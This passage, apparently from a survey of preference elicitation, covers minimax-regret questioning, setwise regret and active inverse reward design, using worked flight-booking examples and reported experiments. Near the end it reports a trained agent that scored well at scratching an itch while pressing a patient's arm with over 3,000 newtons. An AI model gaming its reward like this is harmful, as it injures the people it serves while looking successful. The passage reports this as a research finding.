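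In the car-rental problem, the method needed 63 of about 62 billion constraints and took 15 seconds. In the housing problem, it needed seven and took half a second. It can also stop early with a known margin of error, because the true minimax regret lies between the planner's figure and the adversary's. The planner's figure is a lower bound because it accounts for only the constraints listed so far, and the adversary's figure is an upper bound. One answer seldom changes the problem much, so the constraints from the last round are a good starting point for the next.

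### Which value to ask about

Boutilier and colleagues focus on bound queries. They set the bound in each query at the midpoint of the value's current range, so they only have to choose which value to ask about.

One rule, "halve largest gap", asks about the value with the widest range. If there are n unknown values whose ranges add up to m, then n · log₂(m/ε) questions bring minimax regret down to ε, whatever the answers. For example, if the overnight penalty lies between 0 and 10 and the layover penalty between 0 and 15, then n is 2, m is 25, and ten questions are enough to guarantee a regret of at most 1. But the first question would be about layovers, because that penalty has the wider range, even though neither flight has a layover.

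The "current solution" rule asks about the value with the widest range among those that affect either the option the planner would recommend now or the alternative the adversary used against it. In the example, the planner recommends Y and the adversary's alternative is X, so the only relevant unknown is the overnight penalty. The assistant asks whether it is above 5. A "yes" settles the choice, and a "no" reduces regret from 4 to 1. The rule doesn't guarantee that an answer will reduce regret, but a question about a value that affects neither option is unlikely to reduce it.

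The rule also works with comparisons, by asking the person to choose between the recommendation and the adversary's alternative. Both answers are always possible. The alternative must beat the recommendation under some remaining candidate, or regret would already be zero. The recommendation must beat the alternative under another, or the alternative would have been at least as good a recommendation. The person's answers therefore never contradict one another, even when one is a mistake. A mistaken answer removes the right objective from the set, and the loop continues without detecting the error.

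To test these rules, Boutilier and colleagues simulated customers who answered every question correctly, drawing each customer's utilities at random within the initial bounds. All the questions were bound queries. In the car-rental problem, the initial regret was about 18% of the value of the best car. The current-solution rule cut it to under 2% after 80 questions and almost to zero after 160. For houses, regret fell from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions. Gap-halving did much worse on cars because it asked about combinations of features that no available car has. On problems small enough to allow the comparison, the current-solution rule reduced regret almost as fast as a rule that works out the effect of both answers to every possible midpoint question.

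A customer is unlikely to answer 160 questions to rent a car. The paper defends the number for high-stakes purchases and explains that the problems were made large to test the limits of the computation. The rule was also slow, taking 83 seconds per question on cars, but cutting off the computation after five seconds made almost no difference to the quality of the questions. A faster rule did almost as well in a tenth of a second. It asks about the option that would be best if every unknown value were at its upper bound and the one that would be best if every value were at its lower bound.

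### Plans of many steps

Regan and Boutilier extended the loop to decisions that unfold over time, where every action in every state has its own unknown reward. Planning methods usually work backwards one step at a time, and this suits maximin. It doesn't suit regret, because treating the steps separately would let the adversary use a different reward function at each one. Regan and Boutilier therefore choose the whole policy at once, through its visitation frequencies f:

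make δ as small as possible, subject to r · g − r · f ≤ δ for every policy g and every r in R

If each reward has a lower and an upper bound, the set R of possible reward functions is a box, and checking its corners is enough to find the worst-case regret. But a box with 50 unknown rewards has 2⁵⁰ corners, about 10¹⁵, so constraint generation is used instead of checking them all. The planner's part is a linear program and runs quickly. The adversary's part is harder because it has to find a reward function and the best policy for it together, and the value to maximise is the product of the two. The exact method uses an integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state.

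The planner may also choose at random, which can lower the worst-case regret, as it did for the two flights.

In this setting, the current-solution rule weights each range by how often the reward comes up, either in the planner's policy f or in the adversary's policy g:

score(s, a) = [upper bound − lower bound of r(s, a)] × max( f(s, a), g(s, a) )

A reward uncertain by 1 that the policy collects ten times scores the same as one uncertain by 10 that it collects once. A reward that neither policy collects scores zero.

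Regan and Boutilier tried this on 20 random problems, each with ten states and five actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. They again simulated the answers, without errors. With the current-solution rule, minimax regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or under two per reward. The policy was already close to the best after fewer than 50, and the remaining questions served to prove it. When questioning ended, 67.8% of the original uncertainty, measured as the total width of the ranges, remained. Gap-halving left only 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. The current-solution rule selected no questions about most of the rewards and up to eight about a few that mattered.

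The second task was to divide three units of computing resources between two servers as their clients' demand changes, which gives 90 states, ten actions and 900 reward values. The servers, rather than a person, would answer the questions. A server can work out the value of an allocation only by computationally intensive simulation, so the number of questions matters here too. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 106 different reward values, or 12% of the total.

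Regan and Boutilier also ran versions that planned by maximin. In the computing task, the maximin version of the current-solution rule asked about 68% of the rewards and still did worse on every measure. On the random problems, the regret-driven version guaranteed a higher worst-case value than the maximin versions except at the very start, even though maximin optimises worst-case value. The previous section showed that maximin gives a planner no worst-case reason to ask anything, and these results suggest it is also a poor guide to what to ask. The flight example shows how this can happen. A maximin planner books Y, which does not fly overnight, so a rule based only on the planner's own policy gives the overnight penalty a weight of zero and never asks about it. Regret compares Y with the best alternative under each candidate, so it brings in X and with it the question about the overnight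 penalty.

Maximin was much faster to compute, and both tasks were small. Simulated answers also hide a difficulty. A bound query asks for the reward of one action in one state, but people tend to judge a situation by what it leads to. A traveller asked how good it is to be at the airport two hours early may be thinking of the flight she will catch. Regan and Boutilier raise this problem but do not solve it.

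### The best shortlist is also the best question

The current-solution rule is a heuristic, so its question may not be the best available. Viappiani and Boutilier look for the best choice query with k options. One could find it by computing the minimax regret after every possible answer to every set of k options, but this is very slow. Their theorem replaces this search with an easier problem.

Many websites show a shortlist and let the customer pick from it. The regret of a shortlist S is the most that the customer could lose by having to choose from S instead of from everything on offer:

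SMR(S, R) = max over r in R of [ max over all options x of V(x, r) − max over x in S of V(x, r) ]

Viappiani and Boutilier define the setwise max regret of a shortlist S as the most the person could lose, under any candidate objective in the remaining set R, by choosing their favorite option from S instead of the best option available. A shortlist can also serve as a question. The assistant asks which option the person prefers, drops the candidates that disagree with the answer, and then makes its own recommendation, which need not be on the shortlist. The best question minimizes WR(S, R), the minimax regret that remains after the least helpful answer. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the k-option shortlist with the lowest setwise max regret is also the best k-option question, so offering options the person is likely to want doesn't conflict with learning as much as possible.

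As an example, we bring back flight Z from the first section, which is worth 20 under r1, 0 under r2 and r3, and −10 under r4. If the assistant has to book without asking, its best choice is X, with a worst-case regret of 10. If it can offer two flights, there are three possible pairs.

| Pair | Regret if the traveller must take one of the two | Regret if the assistant books after hearing her choice |
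|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 10 | 10 |
| X and Z | 6 | 4 |
| Y and Z | 4 | 4 |

Y and Z make the best shortlist and, as the theorem requires, no pair is a better question. X is the best single booking but isn't on that shortlist. The converse of the theorem is false, because X and Z are an equally good question but a worse shortlist. A traveller with objective r4 would have to take X and lose 6.

The first of the proof's three steps is that a set works at least as well when used as a question as when used as a shortlist, so WR(S, R) ≤ SMR(S, R). This is because, after hearing the answer, the assistant can book the option the person picked, and it may be able to do better.

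The second step improves any set S by replacing each option with the one the assistant would book if the person picked it. This gives a new set T(S). A traveller who picks X from the pair X and Z has objective r2, r3 or r4, and the assistant would book Y. One who picks Z has objective r1, and the assistant would book Z. So T turns X and Z into Y and Z. Someone who chooses directly from T(S) can always take the option the assistant would have booked for her, or one she likes better, so she loses no more than she would have by answering the question about S. Therefore SMR(T(S), R) ≤ WR(S, R).

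Third, let S* be the shortlist with the lowest setwise regret. For any other set S of the same size,

WR(S, R) ≥ SMR(T(S), R) ≥ SMR(S*, R) ≥ WR(S*, R)

so no set is a better question than S*. If we put S* itself in place of S, both ends of the chain are the same, so all the terms must be equal, and the regret of S* as a shortlist equals its regret as a question. T(S) can have fewer than k options, but this does no harm, since adding options to a shortlist never raises its regret.

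The theorem applies to reward functions of any form, but it assumes that the person always picks the option that is truly best for her, that she chooses from options that are actually available, and that the assistant judges the question as if it were the last. The second step of the proof does not require S to be a choice query, so the argument covers any question with k possible answers, if answered truthfully. By this measure, no yes-or-no question beats the best choice between two available options, so there is no need to ask about hypothetical ones. For plans of many steps, however, the options are whole policies, and Regan and Boutilier warn that these are demanding to compare.

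### If the person may pick the wrong option

A set of candidate objectives has no natural way to account for the person's mistakes, so versions of the theorem that allow for them use a probability distribution over the candidates, called a belief. A shortlist is then valued by the expected value of the option the person picks, and a question by its expected value of information. If the person makes no mistakes, the same result holds. If r1 to r4 are equally likely, the best pair of flights is X and Z, with an expected value of 10, compared with 7.5 for booking X without asking. This differs from the pair that minimises worst-case regret because the belief gives r4 only a quarter of the weight.

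Viappiani and Boutilier consider two kinds of mistake. In the first, the person has the same small chance of picking each wrong option, however bad it is. The theorem still holds, but it now compares sets of at most k options instead of exactly k, because an extra option gives the person another chance to pick wrongly and so can do harm.

The second kind follows the usual formula with the rationality parameter β, in which bad mistakes are rarer than slight ones. Here the two problems can have different answers, but the best shortlist falls short of the best question by at most

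W((k − 1)/e) / β

where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of x · eˣ. For two options this is about 0.28/β, and for ten about 1.1/β. The reason the loss has a limit is that when two options are close in value, picking the wrong one costs little, and when they are far apart, the person seldom does so. For two options the worst case is a difference of about 1.28/β, at which she picks wrongly 22% of the time.

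With β at 0.5, as in the earlier calculations, the limit is 0.56 points, or $5.60 of fare. A traveller choosing between X and Y gets 9 points on average if she never errs and 8.57 if she errs at this rate, so mistakes lower her average by 0.43. In one of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples, with five items and very noisy answers, the best shortlist and the best question were different pairs, but the shortlist was worth only 0.015 less than the best question, far below the limit of 0.28. The limit depends on knowing β and on mistakes following the formula.

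### The cost of exact computation

The theorem makes the search easier, but the number of possible shortlists from n products still grows roughly as n to the power k. Viappiani and Boutilier therefore also tried two shortcuts. Query iteration applies the step T repeatedly until the set stops improving, which can happen too early. If it starts from X and Y in the example, it may stay there, because X and Z tie as the best booking for someone who prefers X to Y. The other shortcut, the "chain of adversaries", starts with the best single recommendation and keeps adding the option that an adversary would use against the list so far. For two options, this is the current-solution rule. The table gives the average time in seconds to choose one set.

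| Problem | Options shown | Exact | Query iteration | Chain of adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 artificial products | 2 | 19 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 187 student rentals | 2 | 38 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 506 Boston houses | 2 | 277 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Products built from 15 features | 3 | 39 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Products built from 15 features | 5 | 742 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The exact method's results did not justify its longer computation time. On the rentals, both shortcuts reduced regret nearly as well as it did. On products built from 15 features, the exact method was ahead for the first 30 questions, but then the shortcuts overtook it. The exact method chose the best question at each step as if it were the last, which does not guarantee the best sequence.

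With the shortcuts, minimax regret reached zero after about 35 questions when each question showed three rentals, and after about 20 when each showed five. The system was already recommending the best rental after about 25 and 10 questions, respectively, but could not yet confirm this. For the first 35 questions, showing the three rentals with the lowest individual regret worked no better than showing three at random. Rentals that are safe choices on their own tend to be similar, so a person's choice among them reveals little. As in the earlier papers, all the customers were simulated.

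For plans of many steps, the exact method is practical only for small problems. Regan and Boutilier found that its running time rises faster than the number of states, almost entirely because of the adversary's integer program. To speed it up, they let the adversary's yes-or-no variables take fractional values. The adversary still finds a reward function in the candidate set, but it may not be the worst one, so the result may understate regret. On random problems, the average error in minimax regret was well under 10%, and in the computing task each calculation took less than three seconds. An underestimate does little harm when choosing a question, but it matters more when deciding whether to stop, because the assistant may promise a smaller loss than the one it risks.

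### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still cite this line of work, often to explain why they take a different approach. For example, *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning and Maximum Likelihood* (2025) argues that computing minimax regret between questions is too slow for a live conversation, and that contradictory answers can rule out every candidate objective. Its method picks questions from a pool of solutions computed beforehand and fits the weights that best explain the answers under the Bradley-Terry model, so a contradictory answer worsens the fit instead of eliminating every candidate.

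*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) and *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) return to shrinking the set itself. They build on methods from marketing research that use the set's analytic centre to choose questions. This is the point where the product of the slack in all the constraints is largest, so it lies well away from every edge. A question that divides the set near this point removes a good part of it whatever the answer. If the set is a box, the analytic centre is the middle of every range, and Boutilier and colleagues had noted that gap-halving is a special case of such a method. Their objection to gap-halving applies to the general method too, because a question that halves the set may concern products that don't exist. The method is more attractive when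 the options are not yet known.

Database researchers have looked for ways to keep regret low while asking users less. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) deals with products that have many attributes, only a few of which matter to any one customer. On artificial and real data, its method achieves low regret with substantially less questioning. A study with real users supports the method's usability, whereas the Toronto experiments above relied on simulated answers.

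*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes a more basic criticism. Regret-based questioning can show how much might still be lost after each answer, but it gives no advance bound on the number of questions needed to reach a given level of regret. Gap-halving does have such a bound, but the faster current-solution rule does not. The paper also notes that a bound on regret holds only for the options that were available when the assistant computed it. An assistant that has proved its booking optimal today may have no idea which flight to choose next month if the layovers differ. The traveller's answers remain useful, but the guarantee no longer holds. A change in the available actions could have the same effect in Regan and Boutilier's random problems, where most of the uncertainty about rewards remained at the end.

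The paper shows how to get a guarantee that carries over. Suppose the unknown objective is a list of weights u, scaled to length 1, and the assistant's estimate is û, also of length 1. Now treat every possible list of weights as if it were an option on offer. The best option for u is u itself, with value u · u = 1, so the regret of choosing û is

1 − û · u = ½ |û − u|²

Reducing the worst-case regret over this artificial set of options to ε²/2 therefore brings the estimate within ε of the true weights, whatever options the assistant faces later. However, the assistant then has to learn every weight, so it would have to ask about layovers even when neither of today's flights has one.

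## Active inverse reward design

Engineers who train AI systems usually write a complete reward function, run it, look at the behaviour, and change the numbers until the behaviour looks right. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. Inverse reward design treats such a function as evidence of what the engineer wants, not as an exact definition of it. Active inverse reward design replaces the trial and error with a series of questions that the AI chooses.

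### A written reward function as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write functions that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, the setting in which they try the AI out. Let π_s be the policy that the AI follows there when it optimises the written function s. If r is the right objective, then

P(she writes s, given r) = exp(β · V(π_s, r)) / Σ exp(β · V(π_s′, r)), summing over every function s′ she could have written

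This is the usual formula for noisy choices, with reward functions as the options. The AI computes V only for the training environment, then uses Bayes' rule to turn the written function into a belief about r.

Suppose the designer of the flight assistant writes r1, which has no overnight penalty, and could have written any of the four candidates. If she tried it only on nonstop daytime flights with the same baggage allowance, all four functions would have bought the same flight, so she would write r1 a quarter of the time whichever objective is right. The belief in each stays at 25%. If she instead tried it on flights X and Y, r1, r2 and r3 would buy X, and r4 would buy Y. With β at 0.5, she writes r1 with probability 0.32 if r1, r2 or r3 is right, and with probability 0.04 if r4 is right. The belief in r4 falls from 25% to about 4%. Her choice of r1 is therefore evidence about night flights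 only if she tried it on one.

People interpret each other's remarks in a similar way. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. In inverse reward design, the sum in the denominator covers the reward functions the designer could have written but didn't. This sum takes the most computation, because the AI has to solve a planning problem for each function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sum over a random sample of the functions or use a shortcut, in which the AI works out how it would behave in the training environment under the written function, then learns from that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times.

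"Inverse Reward Design" tests the method on the robot that meets lava. In the hardest version, the robot had no lava detector. It saw each patch of ground as 50 numbers, and its written reward was a linear function fitted to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target. Inverse reward design combined with worst-case planning kept the robot off the lava far more reliably than optimizing the written function directly. It did worse when the written function used the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target.

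The experimenters generated all of these functions rather than having a person write them. One reviewer for NIPS 2017, which accepted the paper, asked in a published report for a test in which the reward came from a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to dealing with misspecified objectives.

### What a finished reward function leaves out

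Mindermann and colleagues took up that suggestion. They start from the premise that a finished reward function reveals only which behaviour the designer thinks is best. Their example is Alice's shopping agent from the first section. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a night flight, and her training batch has three flights.

| Fare | Layover | Overnight | Fare plus what Alice would pay to avoid the drawbacks |
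|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | yes | yes | 6 + 5 + 3 = 14 |
| $7 | no | yes | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| $8 | yes | no | 8 + 5 = 13 |

Alice stopped revising her function at the $7 flight, which is the best of the three. Let L be what she would pay to avoid a layover and N what she would pay to avoid a night flight. Her finished function shows that the $7 flight beats the $6 one, so L is more than 1, and that it beats the $8 one, so N is less than L + 1. Both conditions can hold if N is zero, so the agent has no reason to think that she minds flying overnight.

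The agent can find out by offering Alice a choice between two bad reward functions. Both ignore layovers. One mainly penalizes price and would lead the agent to buy the $6 flight, while the other mainly penalizes night flights and would lead it to buy the $8 one. Alice would never have settled on either function, but she prefers the $8 flight, which totals 13 for her against 14 for the $6 flight. Both flights have a layover, so L cancels out, and her answer shows that N is more than 2. In the next batch the agent knows to pay at least $2 extra for a daytime flight.

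Comparing suboptimal behaviours also yields more information in total. If four reward functions lead to four different purchases, learning which purchase is best distinguishes four cases. Comparing the purchases two at a time can reveal which of the 24 possible rankings is correct.

### Choosing the next set

The active method works in a loop:

1. The AI starts with a belief over the possible objectives.
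2. It picks a small set of reward functions for which the designer's choice should give the largest information gain.
3. The designer looks at the behaviour that each function leads to in the training environment and picks the best.
4. The AI updates its belief with the formula above, but now the sum covers only the functions in the set.
5. It repeats the process with a new set.

A question has high information gain only if the assistant can't predict the answer and the designer would be sure of it. Suppose the assistant asks her to choose between r1 and r2 when the flights on offer are X and Y. The assistant would buy X under either function, so she has to pick at random, and her answer provides no information. A choice between r1 and r4 amounts to a choice between X and Y and gains about 0.45 bits at β = 0.5, compared with 0.81 bits if she never made mistakes.

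An exhaustive search for the best set takes too long, since there are about 75 million ways to choose five functions from a hundred. Mindermann and colleagues instead build the set greedily. They draw one function at random, then keep adding whichever function raises the information gain most until the set is full. This takes about 400 evaluations for a set of five.

The researchers sample the pool of a hundred reward functions at the start. They call these functions proxies because none of them has to be the right objective. The pool limits only what the AI can ask about, and the AI's belief still covers the full space of possible objectives. A hundred functions already produce most of the behaviours worth comparing, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. The AI works out the behaviour for each function in the pool beforehand, so it does no planning while the designer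 waits.

### Asking for a weight

Choosing among several reward functions can be hard when they differ in many ways at once. Mindermann and colleagues therefore also designed feature queries, in which the AI fixes most of the weights and the designer sets the rest. She might move a slider and watch the behaviour change. She only has to find a setting that gives the best behaviour available, which need not be her true weight.

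The fixed weights determine how much the AI can learn from the slider. Suppose Alice sets the overnight penalty with the slider while the AI holds the price weight at −1. If the AI fixes the layover weight at −5, the agent buys the $7 flight for any penalty below 6. That is the flight she wants, so she can leave the slider at zero and the AI learns nothing new. If the AI fixes the layover weight at 0, the agent buys the $6 flight for penalties below 2 and the $8 flight for penalties above 2. Alice moves the slider past 2, and the AI learns the same thing it learned from the two bad reward functions.

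Mindermann and colleagues use gradient descent to find good fixed weights. It starts from the best of a few random guesses and adjusts the weights in small steps that increase the information gain. When choosing the question, they consider only a few positions for each free weight. One free weight has 9 positions, while three free weights have 3 each, which makes 27 possible reward functions. Even the version that needed the most computation took only a few seconds per question on one graphics processor.

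Many other methods show people two courses of behaviour and ask which is better. Mindermann and colleagues ask about reward functions instead, arguing that these are easier to search because there are usually far fewer features than possible courses of behaviour. They add that a slider lets the designer choose among many options without being overwhelmed, and that any behaviour she sees is at least optimal for some reward function, so it should be easier to judge than random movement. These reasons sound plausible, but Mindermann and colleagues did not test the two approaches against each other.

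### Experiments with simulated designers

The experiments used two tasks. In flight shopping, the agent buys one of 100 flights, each described by 20 random numbers. In "Chilly World", a robot moves around a 10-by-10 grid with walls and 20 objects, some hot and some cold, and should end up near the hot ones. The features are the robot's distances to the objects. The simulated designer answered 20 questions about a single training environment, and the researchers then measured regret in 100 test environments the agent had not seen. The belief normally covered a million candidate reward functions, all equally likely at first, so the researchers could update it exactly.

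The first comparison was limited to 10,000 candidates so that it could include full inverse reward design, in which the designer picks the best function from the whole space. She made this choice 20 times, although normally she would make it once. Other designers chose from small sets picked at random. Larger sets did better on the first question, but after about five questions the small sets had overtaken the full method. By then the full method had found the best behaviour in the training environment, so further choices added little information, while designers choosing from small sets still had to compare worse options.

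Choosing the sets actively improved the results further. With five functions per set, the greedy method clearly beat random sets, and its advantage grew with more questions, probably because a random question seldom addresses the little uncertainty that remains. The greedy method also did as well as picking the best of 10,000 random sets, with a small fraction of the computation. For feature queries with one free weight, choosing both the free feature and the fixed weights gave the best results, but choosing only the feature and setting the other weights to zero offered nearly as good a trade-off between results and computation.

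Mindermann and colleagues also tried objectives that a weighted sum of features cannot express. A traveller might mind an overnight flight only if it has a layover, which requires a term for the two features together. With 20 features there are hundreds of such terms. The questions still offered only linear reward functions, but the inference allowed for the extra terms, and regret stayed low. This works because the AI learns from the behaviour each function leads to, so it can learn about an objective that the function itself can't express.

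When the inference wrongly assumed a linear objective, the belief narrowed but the regret stayed high. An assistant that stops asking questions once its uncertainty is low enough would therefore stop while confident in the wrong objective.

Larger sets and more free weights lowered the total regret over the 20 questions. But the simulated designer chose from a long list as accurately as from a short one, which the researchers call unrealistic. Her answers also followed exactly the formula that the inference assumed, with the same β of 0.5. How often she errs at that β depends on the scale of the rewards. The weights ranged from −9 to 9 over 20 features, so two randomly drawn flights differ by about 26 points on average. Even when two options differ by only 10 points, she would pick the worse one less than 1% of the time. The flight-shopping results therefore show how well the method works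 with a designer who almost never errs.

### Planning on the average reward

These experiments measure the test regret of an agent that plans with the mean of its belief. The assistant does the same when it books X, the night flight, despite a 25% chance that the traveller would much rather have Y. Active inverse reward design therefore drops the worst-case planning that kept the robot off the lava and relies instead on asking enough questions before anything important happens.

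Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, objects that an agent may have to act while it is still learning. He restores caution by making the planner penalize uncertainty. One version uses the worst reward among 10 or 100 functions sampled from the belief. The other subtracts the reward's variance, multiplied by 1 or 100, from its average.

For the flights, with a multiplier of 1, X has a mean of 7.5 and a variance of 18.75, so it scores −11.25. Y has the same value under every candidate and scores 6, so the assistant books Y. If the traveller then says she prefers X, the belief in r4 falls to about 2%, X's score rises to about 8, and the assistant books X.

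In Liampas's experiments on a 12-by-12 grid, subtracting the variance with a multiplier of 1 gave the best balance between safety and reward. The cautious planner took more predictable routes than one that maximised the average reward, but it collected much less reward while the agent was still unsure of the objective. Both planners reached the best possible reward at about the same time, when the agent was nearly sure of the objective. Liampas says the main weakness is "blindness to success", in which a planner may ignore its goal and stay where rewards are certain. He adds that with a high enough multiplier, the planner could prefer a certainly harmful action to a good one whose reward is uncertain.

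Both versions depend on a setting that has little to do with the traveller. The version that uses variance depends on the units, because multiplying every value by a constant multiplies the variance by the square of that constant. If the assistant measured values in dollars instead of points, X would score about −75 after her answer and Y would score 60, so with the same multiplier the assistant would still refuse to book X. The other version depends on the sample size. When the belief in r4 is 2%, a sample of 10 functions misses r4 more than 80% of the time, and a sample of 100 misses it less than 20% of the time. A larger sample therefore makes the planner more cautious, even though the belief hasn't changed.

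### Asking about a batch of environments

Liampas also groups training environments into batches instead of using one at a time, because a single environment seldom brings out everything that a reward function implies. He chooses one set of five reward functions for the whole batch, and the designer picks the best function for each environment separately. The AI updates its belief after every answer and carries it over to the next environment and then to the next batch.

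| Method | Environments per batch | Questions per batch | Answers until the right function was found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One environment, as in the original method | – | – | close after about 50, never exactly |
| 4 batches | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| 11 batches | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| Larger batches | 10 | 3 | 10 |

In the last row, the designer needed only one set of reward functions but had to judge it in ten environments, so the number of answers is a fairer measure of her effort. The batch version needed between a fifth and three fifths as many answers as the single-environment version, and still did better. Asking in new environments helped more than asking again in the same one. The comparison somewhat favors the batch version, because Liampas chose questions for both methods in a way that takes less computation, and stronger ways of choosing them might have helped the original. To save effort, he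 also tried having the designer give one answer for the whole batch, but the belief never settled on one function, since the function that is best in one environment may be the worst in another.

In another test, each new batch introduced features that earlier batches lacked. The AI needed about 40 answers, only a few more than when it saw everything from the start. While the AI was still very uncertain, rewards varied about half as much on the cautious planner's routes as on the other planner's.

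All the designers in this study were also simulated. Liampas points out that a real designer doesn't know the true weights and would struggle to judge a reward function by reading it. He suggests showing the designer the route each function leads to and highlighting where the routes differ.

### Tests with real designers

Neither Mindermann and colleagues nor Liampas put their questions to real people. Other researchers have tested parts of the method on people, with mixed results.

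The inference seems to work with reward functions that people write. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked online workers to tune weights with sliders until a robot followed a given route. Thirty people did this for a grid world and sixty for a robot arm that had to avoid a vase and a person. They tuned either one function for all the environments at once or a separate function for each, and a program then combined the separate functions by inverse reward design. Separate tuning took 51% less time on average and led to 70% less regret in new environments. Part of the gain came from the inference itself, since applying it to the single shared function also lowered regret, though not as much as separate tuning did.

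A further experiment showed a trade-off between how informative a question is and how long it takes to answer, and information gain does not include answering time. In environments where only a few slider settings produced the right route, people took longer to find one than in environments where many did. Their answers also led to lower regret, because they narrowed down the right objective more. The workers had an easier job than a real designer, because the experimenters showed them the route to aim for.

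In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) had a program choose the environments for the designer. The program proposes a traffic scene, the designer writes a reward function that works there, and the program updates its belief and looks for the scene with the largest information gain. Fourteen robotics experts from their own institution used it to teach a simulated car to merge into another lane. With four rounds of design for each method, the resulting functions caused fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than functions designed on random scenes or on the most crowded ones. Some of the scenes that experts rated as the worst failures involved no violation. In several of these, the car narrowly avoided a crash, which a program that counted only crashes would have overlooked.

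*CRED* (2026) applies this idea to comparisons. It first chooses an environment and then a pair of routes within it, and the person compares these routes rather than reward functions. In its experiments, this identified people's reward functions more accurately and with fewer questions than existing methods. The experiments included a study with real users on moving objects and navigation.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, came closest to asking the kind of two-option question that Mindermann and colleagues propose. They showed 11 reinforcement learning practitioners two reward functions at a time and asked which better matched an expert's preferences. The practitioners could see the expert's ranking of 12 recorded episodes, with video clips. They chose the function that trained the better agent 65% of the time, and more than half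 did no better than chance. One complained that it is very hard to look at a reward function and guess what will happen.

The practitioners' success rate rose to between 93% and 95% when they also saw a score for how closely each function's ranking of the episodes agreed with the expert's. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Computing it requires somebody to rank the episodes first, and a ranking of 12 episodes already contains 66 comparisons, which an AI could learn from directly without asking about reward functions. Active inverse reward design is supposed to show the designer what each function leads to, and the practitioners saw no agent trained on either function, so the study doesn't refute the method. It does suggest that designers need to see the behaviour as well as the weights.

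What designers see when they try out a reward function can also mislead them. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in a small grid world, where the agent has to eat as often as possible but can only eat when it isn't thirsty. Even in this simple task, 53% of the experts wrote a function whose best policy was not the one they intended. They tended to score how good each situation was, whereas the training algorithm adds up rewards over time. For example, if being fed while thirsty scores no higher than being hungry but not thirsty, the best policy is to stand by the water and keep drinking.

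Booth and colleagues take this as support for inverse reward design, since it shows that written reward functions are observations about a goal, not definitions of it. It also makes the inference harder, because most of the experts (68%) had fitted their function to one particular algorithm or its settings. If the designer was watching a partly trained agent that happened to behave well, but the AI assumes perfect optimisation, it will compute the wrong π_s and conclude that she wanted an agent that stands by the water.

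Language models now write many reward functions and revise them after seeing how the trained agent performs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such systems, several of which need no person to judge the behaviour. Two of its authors watched videos of the trained agents and rated whether they had completed the task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's own score on simple robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots, where success depends on things that are hard to see, such as force or speed.

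One agent that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A designer choosing between reward functions by watching the videos could easily have picked the one that produced this behavior. The AI couldn't detect this problem from the formula for her choice, because the formula uses the same β for force, which she can't see, as for a route, which she can.

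## Objectives that differ but lead to the same behaviour

Active inverse reward design scores a question by how much the answer should reveal about the designer's objective. Some of that information is useless, because objectives with different weights often lead to the same behaviour, as r1, r2 and r3 do in the flight example.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, compared 3,000 random sets of weights with a user's true weights for a simulated car on a three-lane road with one other driver. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values, because many sets of weights produce nearly the same driving.

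### What makes two objectives equivalent

Two reward functions are behaviourally equivalent, for a given purpose, if they agree on everything the purpose requires. For booking one flight, they only need to share a best option. If the best flight may sell out, they should also rank the rest in the same order. Predicting how often the traveller will pick the worse of two flights requires them to agree on the difference in value between the flights. Doubling r1's values changes neither the best flight nor the ranking, but with the same rationality parameter β, the formula for noisy choices predicts fewer mistakes.

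Equivalence also depends on the setting. Reward functions that differ only in the value of lava are equivalent wherever there is no lava. Other differences cancel out over a whole route. If a robot earns a point for entering the kitchen and loses one for leaving it, every route that starts and ends outside the kitchen has the same total reward as it would without these points. Skalse and colleagues compare data sources and uses of a learned reward by which changes to the reward function leave each unaffected. If a change affects neither the data nor the planned use, the resulting ambiguity is harmless.

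With r1 to r4 equally likely, the assistant has 2 bits of uncertainty about the objective but only 0.81 bits about which flight is better. If it scores questions by how much they reveal about the better flight, the night question provides all 0.81 bits. The window-or-aisle question, which provided the most information about the objective, provides only 0.31. The layover question provides 0.12, because a "yes" identifies r2 and so rules out r4, but even this score overstates the question's value to the booking.

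The assistant also does not need certainty when two options are nearly tied. If the overnight penalty is either 3.9 or 4.1 points, the assistant does not know which flight is better, but the wrong choice leaves the traveller only 0.1 points, or a dollar, worse off.

A rule for choosing questions can focus on behaviour and still pick the wrong one. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two situations. In the first, one action is worth either 5 or 7 and the other is worth 1, so the AI already knows what to do. In the second, each action is worth 2 or 3, and the AI does not know which is better. An older method asks about the situation where it is least sure how often the person would take each action. It chooses the first, because someone who sometimes makes mistakes will make fewer when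 the gap in value is larger, and the AI does not know whether the gap is 4 or 6.

### Comparing paths that could cost the most

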